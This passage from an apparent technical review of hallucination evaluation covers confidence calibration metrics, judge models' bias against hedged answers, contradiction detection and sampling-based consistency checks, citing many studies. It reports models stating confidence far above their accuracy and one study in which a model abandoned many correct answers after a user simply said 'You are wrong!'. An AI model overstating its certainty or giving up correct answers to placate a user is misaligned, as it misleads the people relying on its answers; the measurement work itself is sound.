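Here *N* is the number of answers and *n*ₘ the number in bin *m*.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Each of the 80 right answers adds (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 and each of the 20 wrong ones adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the score is (0.2 + 18.05) / 100 = 0.1825. If the generator had stated 80% every time, the score would have been 0.16.

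AUROC depends only on how well a score ranks false answers as more suspect than correct ones. It is 0.5 in both cases because every answer has the same confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 80% can't distinguish the 20 false answers from the rest if every answer receives it.

The table adds two generators that also get 80 of 100 answers right, but whose confidence varies between answers. For both, 48 of the 50 answers with higher confidence are right, compared with 32 of the other 50.

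| Generator | Confidence it states | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% for every answer | 15 points | 0.183 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| C | 96% for the surer half, 64% for the rest | 0 | 0.134 | 0.75 |
| D | 99% for the surer half, 98% for the rest | 18.5 points | 0.193 | 0.75 |

D has a very high calibration error and the worst Brier score. But it works exactly as well as C for deciding which answers to check first, if the evaluator starts with the answers scored 98. AUROC is therefore the first measure to look at for finding hallucinations. Calibration error matters when the percentages themselves are used, for example to decide whether an answer is safe to use unchecked.

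### What generators state and how often they are right

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested one leading model from each of six companies on 41 questions about a made-up collection of finance and insurance documents. The models searched the documents themselves and returned an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files they relied on. Each model tried every question three times with only the relevant documents ("clean") and three times with the whole collection ("buried").

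Sánchez gives the fullest figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, as the models whose stated confidence varied least and most usefully. For answers stated at 90% or more, the results were:

| Model and condition | Answers at 90% or more | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, clean | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, buried | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
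| Fable 5, clean | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5, buried | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol behaved almost exactly like generator A. Fable 5 was close to calibrated in this range but not below it. Of the 46 answers it gave with a stated confidence of 80% to 89%, only 65% were right.

If answers in the same confidence range count as ties, the published counts also give a rough AUROC for the whole collection of about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6-sol. Fable 5's confidence scores would therefore help someone decide which answers to check, while GPT-5.6-sol's would hardly help.

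The gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the grading program rejected some right answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants would turn 46 answers, about 3% of the total, from wrong to right. By the original grades, the six models stated 72% of their wrong answers with at least 80% confidence, but about half of them by a more generous regrading. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only 41 questions, two of them defective, but confident errors remained common under every grading that Sánchez tried.

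GPT-5.6-sol appeared much better calibrated on an easier test in the same study, a quiz about reading charts. Its stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and it got 97.1% of the answers right. Its confidence was almost the same on the document test, where its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower. The close match on the quiz is weak evidence that the model can judge its own accuracy, because a model that always states about 98% will look calibrated on any test where it gets about 98% right.

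Psychologists have long found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found the same effect in 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. On school-level reading questions, o3 stated 76% confidence but answered 98% correctly. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 81% confidence but answered only 42% correctly.

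To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked each model to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from life tables. The models' stated confidence was higher for the 20-year margin than for the one-year margin, but the increase was too small. For one year, they stated 34.2% on average, compared with a true figure of 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5%, compared with 92.0%.

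The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six, apparently on these lifespan questions alone. There are two reasons not to expect 0.94 elsewhere. First, the wording of a lifespan question shows how hard it is, since a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one, while nothing in a question about record-holding bridges indicates that the generator's memory is faulty. Second, some models seem to have memorized the life tables. A judge model found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but in almost none from the two Claude reasoning models.

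Michael and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles a scoring prompt. They showed each model a short passage, a question and an answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked for the probability that it was correct. The answers actually came from an existing dataset, and only 52% were right. The average probability was 54% for OpenAI's o3, between 60% and 77% for most of the others, 89% for Claude Haiku 3, and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. An average of 96% is surprising because the model could check the answers against the passage. The prompt also told the models not to change their earlier answer, which may have led Claude Sonnet 4 to stand by it.

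o3's calibration error in this test was only 0.02, or two points. That sounds excellent, but a model that gave 54% to every answer, true or false, would have scored just as well.

### How sure the judge is of its verdict

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured whether judges' confidence indicates when their verdicts are wrong. The judges were five decision models, which return a fixed label and its probability without writing any text, and gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model that wrote a verdict with its own probability estimate. They labelled 9,852 items for five kinds of error: contradicting known facts, fabricating facts, departing from a source, contradicting oneself and ignoring instructions.

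The researchers calculated an AUROC for the judges' confidence in their verdicts, which is the chance that a judge is more confident in a randomly chosen correct verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Averaged over the five kinds of error, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 for OpenAI's gpt-6-luna to 0.73 for two of the other decision models. It was highest for fabrications (0.75) and departures from a source (0.74), and lowest for ignored instructions (0.64).

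The two GPT-6 models were the most overconfident. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 16 to 18 points, compared with 4 to 12 for the other four models. The numbers aren't fully comparable, because gpt-6-sol wrote down an estimate while the decision models returned label probabilities. gpt-6-sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts. An evaluator who accepted those verdicts and had a person check the rest would miss 69% of its errors.

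Confidence was more useful for deciding when to consult a second model. When the strongest decision model passed on the 20% to 30% of items where its confidence was lowest, balanced accuracy rose by 1.9 to 3.3 points for fabrications, factual contradictions and departures from a source. It rose by only 0.7 points for ignored instructions and did not rise for self-contradictions. The researchers chose the best settings on the same items they reported, but choosing them on separate items lowered the results by at most half a point.

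### Assertive wording and internal confidence

Assertiveness is the one part of this that a judge can score well from the text alone. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash examples of hedged and unhedged sentences, with scores from 0 to 1 based on how decisive people find such wording. For short texts, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.884. A scoring prompt with a few such examples would probably work better than one that only asks for a confidence score.

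Assertive wording is a poor guide to the generator's internal confidence. Gani and colleagues scored how assertively models worded each step of the reasoning they wrote before answering, and compared the scores with estimates of the model's internal confidence in that step. They based these estimates on token probabilities, the model's internal states, and whether the model repeated the step when restarted from the same point. The scores often didn't match the estimates. Training a model to reason did not by itself improve the match, and prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly didn't help reasoning models.

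One of the models, QwQ-32B, got 87% of a set of mathematics olympiad problems right and 11% of a set of very hard expert questions, but its average assertiveness fell only from 0.75 to 0.55. For a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell from 63% to 6% and assertiveness from 0.83 to 0.68. A reader would notice a slightly more tentative tone but could not tell from it that around 90% of the answers to the expert questions were wrong.

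These results come from working notes, not final answers, where the wording may be more polished. Internal confidence is also hard to measure. On the expert questions, the three estimates for QwQ-32B were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, so the size of any mismatch depends on which estimate a researcher uses. But the direction of the mismatch agrees with earlier research on ordinary answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews that research and notes that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" often appear in models' answers but don't reliably reflect how certain the models are.

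### What hedging does to a judge's verdict

The wording can also affect scores that don't measure confidence. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test of whether judges mark an answer differently when it contains a phrase such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently". The test started with 2,000 answers to trivia and general knowledge questions, each labelled right or wrong by people. GPT-4o added such phrases to the answers without changing the facts, and human annotators checked the results. The judges then marked each altered answer correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer.

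These are the results for 1,000 of the answers, 844 right and 156 wrong, which GPT-4 had written:

| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain | Wrong answers rejected, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
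| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Four of the five judges rejected more answers when the answers contained a hedge, whether they were right or wrong. The fifth, GPT-4-turbo, rejected slightly fewer. An evaluator who tested one of those four judges only on wrong answers would conclude that hedges make it more accurate. Phrases that expressed certainty had much smaller effects, and usually also made judges a little stricter.

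The wording barely affected the human judges' accuracy. Three groups of three people marked 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain versions, 87.0% on the hedged versions and 87.3% on the emphatic versions.

Adding hedges to answers can greatly raise the measured hallucination rate. GPT-4o, as the judge, would have marked about 19% of the 1,000 plain answers as wrong, not far above the true 15.6%. With hedges added, it would have marked about 36% as wrong, even though the facts in the answers were the same.

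A fair objection to the test is that some of the added phrases do more than express doubt. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives one, which a judge might reasonably treat as a partial refusal. GPT-4o also added the phrases whether or not the original generator was uncertain, so EMBER measures how hedges affect judges' verdicts, not whether the hedges were justified.

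The researchers ran a related test with pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. GPT-4o picked the right one 93.3% of the time when both were plain, and 88.3% when only the right one had a hedge. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is below chance. In a separate comparison, Llama-3-70B chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% once GPT-4o's answers had hedges added.

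### Whether newer judges still do it

All five EMBER judges are now obsolete, and nobody appears to have published the same test on their successors. The larger judges generally changed their verdicts less often, which gives some reason to hope that newer models do better. But GPT-4o, the most capable of the five, still failed badly on the single-answer task.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). It reports that model judges' best-known bias, favouring an answer because of its place in the prompt, has almost disappeared from judges released in 2026, but that an emotional tone and appeals to authority still changed their verdicts. For emotional tone, 90% of the variation in changed verdicts came from which text the judges read, so some rewritten answers changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. If hedges work in a similar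 way, a test with only a few examples could easily miss the problem.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tests the opposite of hedging by making one of two candidate answers sound more assertive and measuring how much this shifts the outcome. The shift was at most 2 percentage points with the most resistant judging method, 4 to 11 with the ordinary method, and 8 to 14 with the most susceptible one, where the judge seems to have given the assertive answer extra credit for qualities such as fluency and authority. This suggests that evaluators can reduce the problem by changing how they run the judge, without waiting for a better one.

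Assertiveness is also one of twelve biases that *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for. Most of the judges tested had several severe biases, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model from early 2025, was highly susceptible to some of them.

Newer judges probably still respond to tone, but nobody knows how much a current judge marks down an honest "I'm not sure". Testing a particular judge takes little work. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model rewrite a wrong answer as an expert's statement of absolute certainty, without changing its main claim or adding sources. An evaluator could use the same method to make a hedged and an assertive version of each of a few dozen right and wrong answers, then count how many verdicts change between versions.

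### What this costs a generator that hedges honestly

Generator C has less confidence in 50 of its 100 answers, and this is justified because 18 of its 20 errors are among them. If C begins each of those 50 answers with a hedge and generator A, which has the same 20 errors, never hedges, a judge that reacts to hedges as GPT-4o did in EMBER will flag about 22 of A's answers and about 30 of C's. C gets the worse hallucination rate even though it expresses its uncertainty more honestly, and more than 80% of the extra flags are on correct answers.

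Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations. By that definition, A has 20 hallucinations and C has two, so the ranking is even less accurate.

If developers use such a judge to choose between versions of a model, or to reward a model during training, they will tend to get a model that hedges less. Similarly, Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer answers that sound sure, training on their preferences may teach a model to report more confidence than it should.

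Sato's judge seemed to reward hedging in some of the tarot answers, so the bias doesn't always run in one direction. A scoring prompt about speculation encourages the judge to reward "perhaps", while one about matching a reference answer may lead it to treat the word as a failure to answer. Judges can also miss important changes in certainty, as Chen and colleagues found with scientific claims.

EMBER reports that changing the judges' prompts helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. It may be more reliable to remove the hedges before a judge checks the facts. The claim-by-claim method already does part of this, because splitting an answer into separate claims can reduce "I'm not sure, but the bridge opened in 1937" to "the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937". A separate prompt can then score the assertiveness of the original sentence. The evaluator can report the share of claims that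 are false and hedged separately from the share that are false and unhedged, and readers can decide how much to forgive the hedged ones.

Stripping out hedges before judging doesn't work when the hedge is part of the claim. "The drug may reduce pain" and "the drug reduces pain" are different medical claims, so a program that strips out "may" changes the claim the judge is supposed to check.

### Training models to state better confidence

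By 2026 several groups had trained models to state confidence that matches their accuracy, with real success on the kinds of question they trained on. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a simple reward. A model that states confidence *p* earns 2*p* − *p*² if its answer is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

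> *q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)²

which is highest when *p* equals *q*. Generator A, with *q* = 0.8, would earn 0.6175 by stating 95% and 0.64 by stating 80%. The difference of 0.0225 is the same as the difference between its two Brier scores.

After training, the model's calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Its accuracy changed little, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The improvement came from more than lowering every confidence score by the same amount, because a model that always stated 35.8% confidence would have had a Brier score of 0.230. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

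Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning wherever it was unsure of a fact. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, so 41% still had none.

Rewards of this kind have a weakness that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, traced to the state of the model before training. The three models they examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their answers, including wrong ones. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for things it has tried, so a model that hardly ever states 40% has few chances to discover that 40% would have earned more. In their analysis, the training pressure on each confidence value is

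> *π*ᵢ × (*u*ᵢ − *J*)

where *π*ᵢ is the probability that the model states value *i*, *u*ᵢ is the expected reward for stating it, and *J* is the current average reward. When *π*ᵢ is close to zero the pressure is too, however good the value would be.

Their remedy is to show the model worked examples before the reinforcement learning starts, with equal numbers at every level of confidence. The target confidence for each example is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the score for this particular answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight other sets, most of them factual questions.

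| Training | Mathematics: calibration error | Mathematics: AUROC | Other questions: calibration error | Other questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 points | 0.72 | 46.9 points | 0.66 |
| Calibration reward | 14.5 points | 0.82 | 31.2 points | 0.69 |
| Worked examples, then reward | 8.6 points | 0.86 | 18.2 points | 0.71 |

The mathematics results are good, but the other questions are closer to what people usually mean by hallucination. On those, the best version was still off by 18 points, and its AUROC was 0.71, only slightly better than the untrained model's 0.66. A developer who trains confidence on problems with easily checked answers can't assume the training will carry over to other subjects, such as biographies or bridges.

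Small changes in the training examples can also ruin the result. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, to train it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. The preregistered plan kept only the questions where the most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn false answers. This removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. The trained model stated high confidence almost every time, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

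In an unplanned step, Cacioli then put the missing questions back, and the AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. But the model now almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and the share of questions it got right fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. It was right on 77% of the answers it stated at 95% and on 22% of the 494 it stated at 5%. Discarding those 494 answers because of their low stated confidence would have removed about 110 correct ones.

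## Scoring coherence

A judge can score coherence by comparing the statements in an answer with each other, without outside evidence or access to the generator.

### Contradictions inside one answer

Suppose the generator had added a sentence to the bridge answer:

> The Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge, which opened in New York in 1964, has a main span of 1,298 metres.

The new sentence is true, and it contradicts the claim that the Golden Gate's 1,280-metre span was the longest until 1981. A judge can see the contradiction from the numbers alone, but can't tell which statement is false.

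Now suppose the generator had added this instead:

> The Golden Gate Bridge held the record for 44 years.

The real figure is 27 years, but the false figure of 44 agrees with the earlier false statement, because 1981 is 44 years after 1937. A judge that scored coherence correctly would score this version, which has two false statements, higher than the version with one.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, tested how well judges find contradictions. They prompted the judge to decide whether a document contradicts itself, and to quote the contradictory sentences or return an empty list. They used 891 documents averaging about 37 sentences, and roughly half of the documents had one inconsistent sentence.

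| Judge and method | Contradictory documents flagged | Sound documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked once | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, majority of several runs | 79% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, asked to review its verdict | 67% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, asked once | 62% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, majority of several runs | 61% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, asked to review its verdict | 27% | 12% |

The false alarms are a serious problem if contradictions are rare. If 5 answers in 100 contradicted themselves, GPT-4o, asked once, would flag about 4 of them along with 38 of the 95 sound ones. Asking GPT-4o to review its verdict removed most of the false alarms but made it miss some more contradictions, which would often be an improvement overall. The same instruction made Llama miss nearly three quarters of the contradictions.

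The judge sometimes gave the correct verdict without finding the contradiction. When GPT-4o correctly flagged a document, it quoted the inconsistent sentence only 70% of the time, so it located the error in 54% of the contradictory documents. The researchers also tried deleting the quoted sentences and asking again until the judge found nothing more. This raised the 54% to 63%, but the judge quoted about six sentences per flagged document instead of two, whether or not the document contained a contradiction.

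Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, can also miss contradictions in long texts. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on research papers about microbes and cancer, in which a human reader had found 13 contradictions. Given the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found only one of them. Given just the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12 and Gemini found 11, so the models could evidently recognise a contradiction once someone had located the passages. GPT-5 also found five contradictions in the full papers that the human had missed, but it invented or misread two others.

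An evaluator can split a long answer into claims and give the judge two at a time, so the judge doesn't have to search the whole answer for contradictions. Five claims make only 10 pairs, but 40 claims make 780. Comparing only claims about the same person, place or event would reduce the number of pairs, but it could miss a contradiction that depends on several claims together.

Tests with inserted errors may also make judges look better than they are. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) put 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 AI research papers and had automated systems review them. The best system, which wrote four reviews of each paper, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims and fewer of those in minor details. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real errors, it raised a similar concern only 26% of the time. The two results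 aren't quite comparable, since many of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics or physics and their errors weren't necessarily contradictions. But human raters thought about a third of a sample of the inserted contradictions didn't flow naturally from the surrounding sentences, which may have made them easier to catch.

### Asking the generator for a second version

A false claim may appear only once in a generator's answer, with nothing else there to contradict it. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* by having the generator write each sentence again.

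In one example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955. A program reduced this to "He; was born; _" and asked ChatGPT to write a sentence that filled the gap. ChatGPT wrote that Freeman was born in 1960. A judge then received both sentences and the text before them, explained whether the sentences contradicted each other, and answered yes or no.

Freeman was born in 1957, so both sentences were false. Both statements were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, so picking the better one is a poor way to correct an answer. The researchers instead had the judge remove the disputed detail, which left the statement that Freeman was born in the United States.

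For 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, the method found a contradictory second version. The second version came from a new request, so this figure doesn't measure contradictions within a single answer. When ChatGPT judged its own sentences, it detected 83% of the contradictions, and 84% of the pairs it flagged were real ones. The human annotators could not settle 35.2% of the contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search, so the method can raise doubts about claims that an informed judge would have to mark NOT FOUND. But it used 79 times as many tokens as writing the original text.

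### Consistency across several answers

The more usual approach is to repeat the whole question:

1. Ask the generator the same question several times, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can vary.
2. Compare the answers by meaning, so that "1964" and "It lost the record in 1964" count as the same.
3. Turn the amount of disagreement into a score.

Suppose the question is when the Golden Gate Bridge lost its record for the longest suspension span. Of ten answers, six give 1964, three give 1981 and one gives 1957.

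SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, compares an original answer with the extra ones. One of its versions, described in *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* (Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), uses a judge prompt. For each sentence in the original answer, the judge assesses whether each extra answer supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and "NA" as 0.5, and the sentence's hallucination score is the average across the extra answers.

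If the original answer was 1981, three of the ten extra answers support it and seven don't, so the score is 0.7. If the original was 1964, the score is 0.4. The true answer gets the better score, but 0.4 is still high enough to cast doubt on it.

Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely the answers are spread. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It usually does this with a small entailment model. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

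> semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

For groups of 6, 3 and 1, this gives

> −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

If all ten answers give 1981, which is wrong, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −(1 × ln 1) = 0. SelfCheckGPT's score for 1981 would also be 0, which is the best possible score under both methods.

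Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, convert semantic entropy to a confidence score by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. The mixed answers get 0.61, and the ten identical wrong answers get 1. Bouchard and Chauhan also point out that semantic entropy doesn't score the original answer specifically. It is 0.90 nats whether the user saw 1964 or 1981, so it can show that the question is risky but not which answer to distrust.

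High entropy doesn't always indicate a hallucination either. A generator asked to name a suspension bridge could give ten different correct answers and get the maximum entropy. Sampling works best on questions with one short right answer.

For longer answers, an evaluator can measure disagreement about one claim at a time. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that sorts 25 extra answers by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, then calculates the entropy of the three groups. The entropy is zero if all 25 answers support the claim, but also if they all contradict it, because either way they form a single group. SelfCheckGPT's average would be 1 in the second case, so it is the safer choice for checking a particular claim.

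### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors like the ten identical wrong answers. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 extra answers all had the same meaning as the original. They then tested how well several methods distinguished errors from correct answers to trivia and science questions, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These are the ranges of AUROC:

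| Method | Errors that varied | Errors that repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail, because it measures disagreement between samples and the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. The fall in P(True) is more informative, because that method relies on the model's own judgement of whether its answer is true. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer is apparently also more likely to judge it to be true.

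How common these errors are matters more. In tests on nine models from two families, errors that varied became much less frequent as the models got larger, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. If this continues with newer models, sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. However, the largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for current leading models.

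The simplest explanation for a repeated error is that the model learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also be certain of a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then put each question in a different prompt. One prompt sounded like a child asking for help with a school project, and another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test.

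Some of the answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those were above the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones. The researchers found such errors with all three of their certainty measures, including semantic entropy. Of the methods they tested for filtering out uncertain answers, the one based on the diversity of sampled answers let the most hallucinations through.

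Wrong answers to the Alice and Bob prompt may have come from the model imitating a weak student. The prompt says that Alice is the smarter student and that Bob, who answers the questions, needs only half marks to pass. The child's prompt gives no such reason to answer badly, but it also produced high-certainty errors.

### Answers that change with the prompt

In that experiment, sampling the altered prompt more times would have missed some errors that the plain question exposed, so it helps to vary the prompt as well as repeat it.

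Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call the resulting changes *prompt multiplicity*. They tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model's choice changed between versions of a prompt. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they varied only the order of the options. At least half of the answers changed for most of the models, although overall accuracy hardly moved. On Wiki-FACTOR, they varied the wording, and around 40% of the answers changed for several of the largest models. They did not check that every paraphrase kept the original meaning, so some of those changes may have been justified.

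Two models with almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT show why this is worth measuring:

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions on which the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 were equally accurate, but Llama 2's errors depended more on the order of the options. Llama 3 was more likely to give the same wrong answer every time, so detecting its errors would more often require outside evidence, whereas repeating a question with the options reordered would reveal more of Llama 2's. Some of Llama 2's correct answers were also partly luck, since a different order would have made them wrong.

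The measure counts a question as changed if any two versions of the prompt produce different choices, so testing more versions can raise the figure but never lower it. Results from studies that used different numbers of versions therefore aren't comparable.

Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether four detection methods, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, measured correctness or only consistency. On three sets of questions, they compared each method's average scores for right and wrong answers and for stable and unstable ones. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. None of those 6 involved TruthfulQA, where the models' errors were mostly stable misconceptions. Significance doesn't measure the size of a difference, but these results are about what one would expect from methods that don't check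 answers against any evidence.

Challenging an answer can't replace rephrasing the question as a test of coherence, because a model may change its answer only because the user objected. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested how models responded when the user replied "You are wrong!" Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 correct answers to 49, because it abandoned 93 correct answers and fixed 11 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 went from 133 to 114, and Gemini 3 Pro from 169 to 166.

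### Judging, sampling or both

Bouchard and Chauhan compared sampling with judging on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. For each question, the generator produced an original answer and 15 more. The judge received only the question and the original answer, and could reply "Correct" (1), "I am not sure" (0.5) or "Incorrect" (0). They also tested scores based on token probabilities, and an ensemble that took a weighted average of all the scores.

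The table gives the best F1 of each type for answers by Gemini 1.0 Pro. F1 here measures how well a score identifies correct answers.

| Questions | Sampling | Token probabilities | Judge | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| School science (AI2-ARC) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| General knowledge (NQ-Open) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| General knowledge (PopQA) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
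| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics (SVAMP) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Sampling beat judging on all six sets. The gap was widest for mathematics. On SVAMP, the best sampling score had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.51 for the best judge. But the judges had to reply with only a verdict, so they couldn't work through the arithmetic. The judges were also two now-obsolete models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Bouchard and Chauhan acknowledge that newer judges or different prompts might do better. The results are good evidence against this way of judging, but weaker evidence against judging in general.

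The ensemble beat the best sampling score on one set, tied with it on two and did slightly worse on three. An evaluator also needs labelled answers to choose the ensemble's weights. Its main advantage is that it reduces the risk of picking a bad score, since no single score was best on every set.

The experiments on repeated errors provide a somewhat newer comparison, between semantic entropy and P(True), which is a form of judging. Semantic entropy did better on errors that varied, with all four models and both sets of questions, but P(True) did better in seven of the eight comparisons on errors that repeated. Which method finds more hallucinations therefore depends on how many of a generator's errors repeat, and an evaluator usually doesn't know that in advance.

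Sampling is also much more expensive. Suppose an evaluator wants to check a five-sentence answer:

- A judge can score it in one call.
- SelfCheckGPT's prompt version with ten extra answers takes ten more calls to the generator and 50 to the judge, one for each combination of a sentence and an extra answer.

Semantic entropy replaces the judge with a small entailment model. Grouping ten short answers takes up to 90 checks, because there are 45 pairs and the program checks each in both directions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found that semantic entropy was the strongest single method on trivia and biomedical questions, but required considerably more computation than the alternatives, which needed only one pass through the model. Bouchard and Chauhan recommend avoiding entailment-based scores when a system has to respond quickly. Token probabilities,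 where available, require almost no extra computation.

Sampling also requires access to the generator. An evaluator who has only saved answers, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn the model, can still send them to a judge.

Using both sampling and a judge makes sense when access and cost allow, because a judge can catch some of the errors that sampling misses. But if the generator is also the judge, it may accept the error it keeps repeating. A different model is less likely to share that error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* also describes detectors trained on a generator's internal states. Adding a second model's internal states raised the AUROC for repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

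## Choosing the judge: the same model, a similar one or a different one

The generator is usually the easiest judge to use, because the people running the evaluation already have access to it. If it is also the best model available, any other judge will be weaker. But a model that grades its own answers may accept the mistakes it made when writing them.

### Two arguments about self-grading

Suppose the generator never properly learned about the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge and so wrote that the Golden Gate Bridge held its record until 1981. It has the same gap when it judges the answer, so it will still rate the sentence as true. But if the generator usually gives 1964 and happened to write 1981, it could well detect the mistake. If this argument is right, self-grading should catch slips of this kind but miss errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge.

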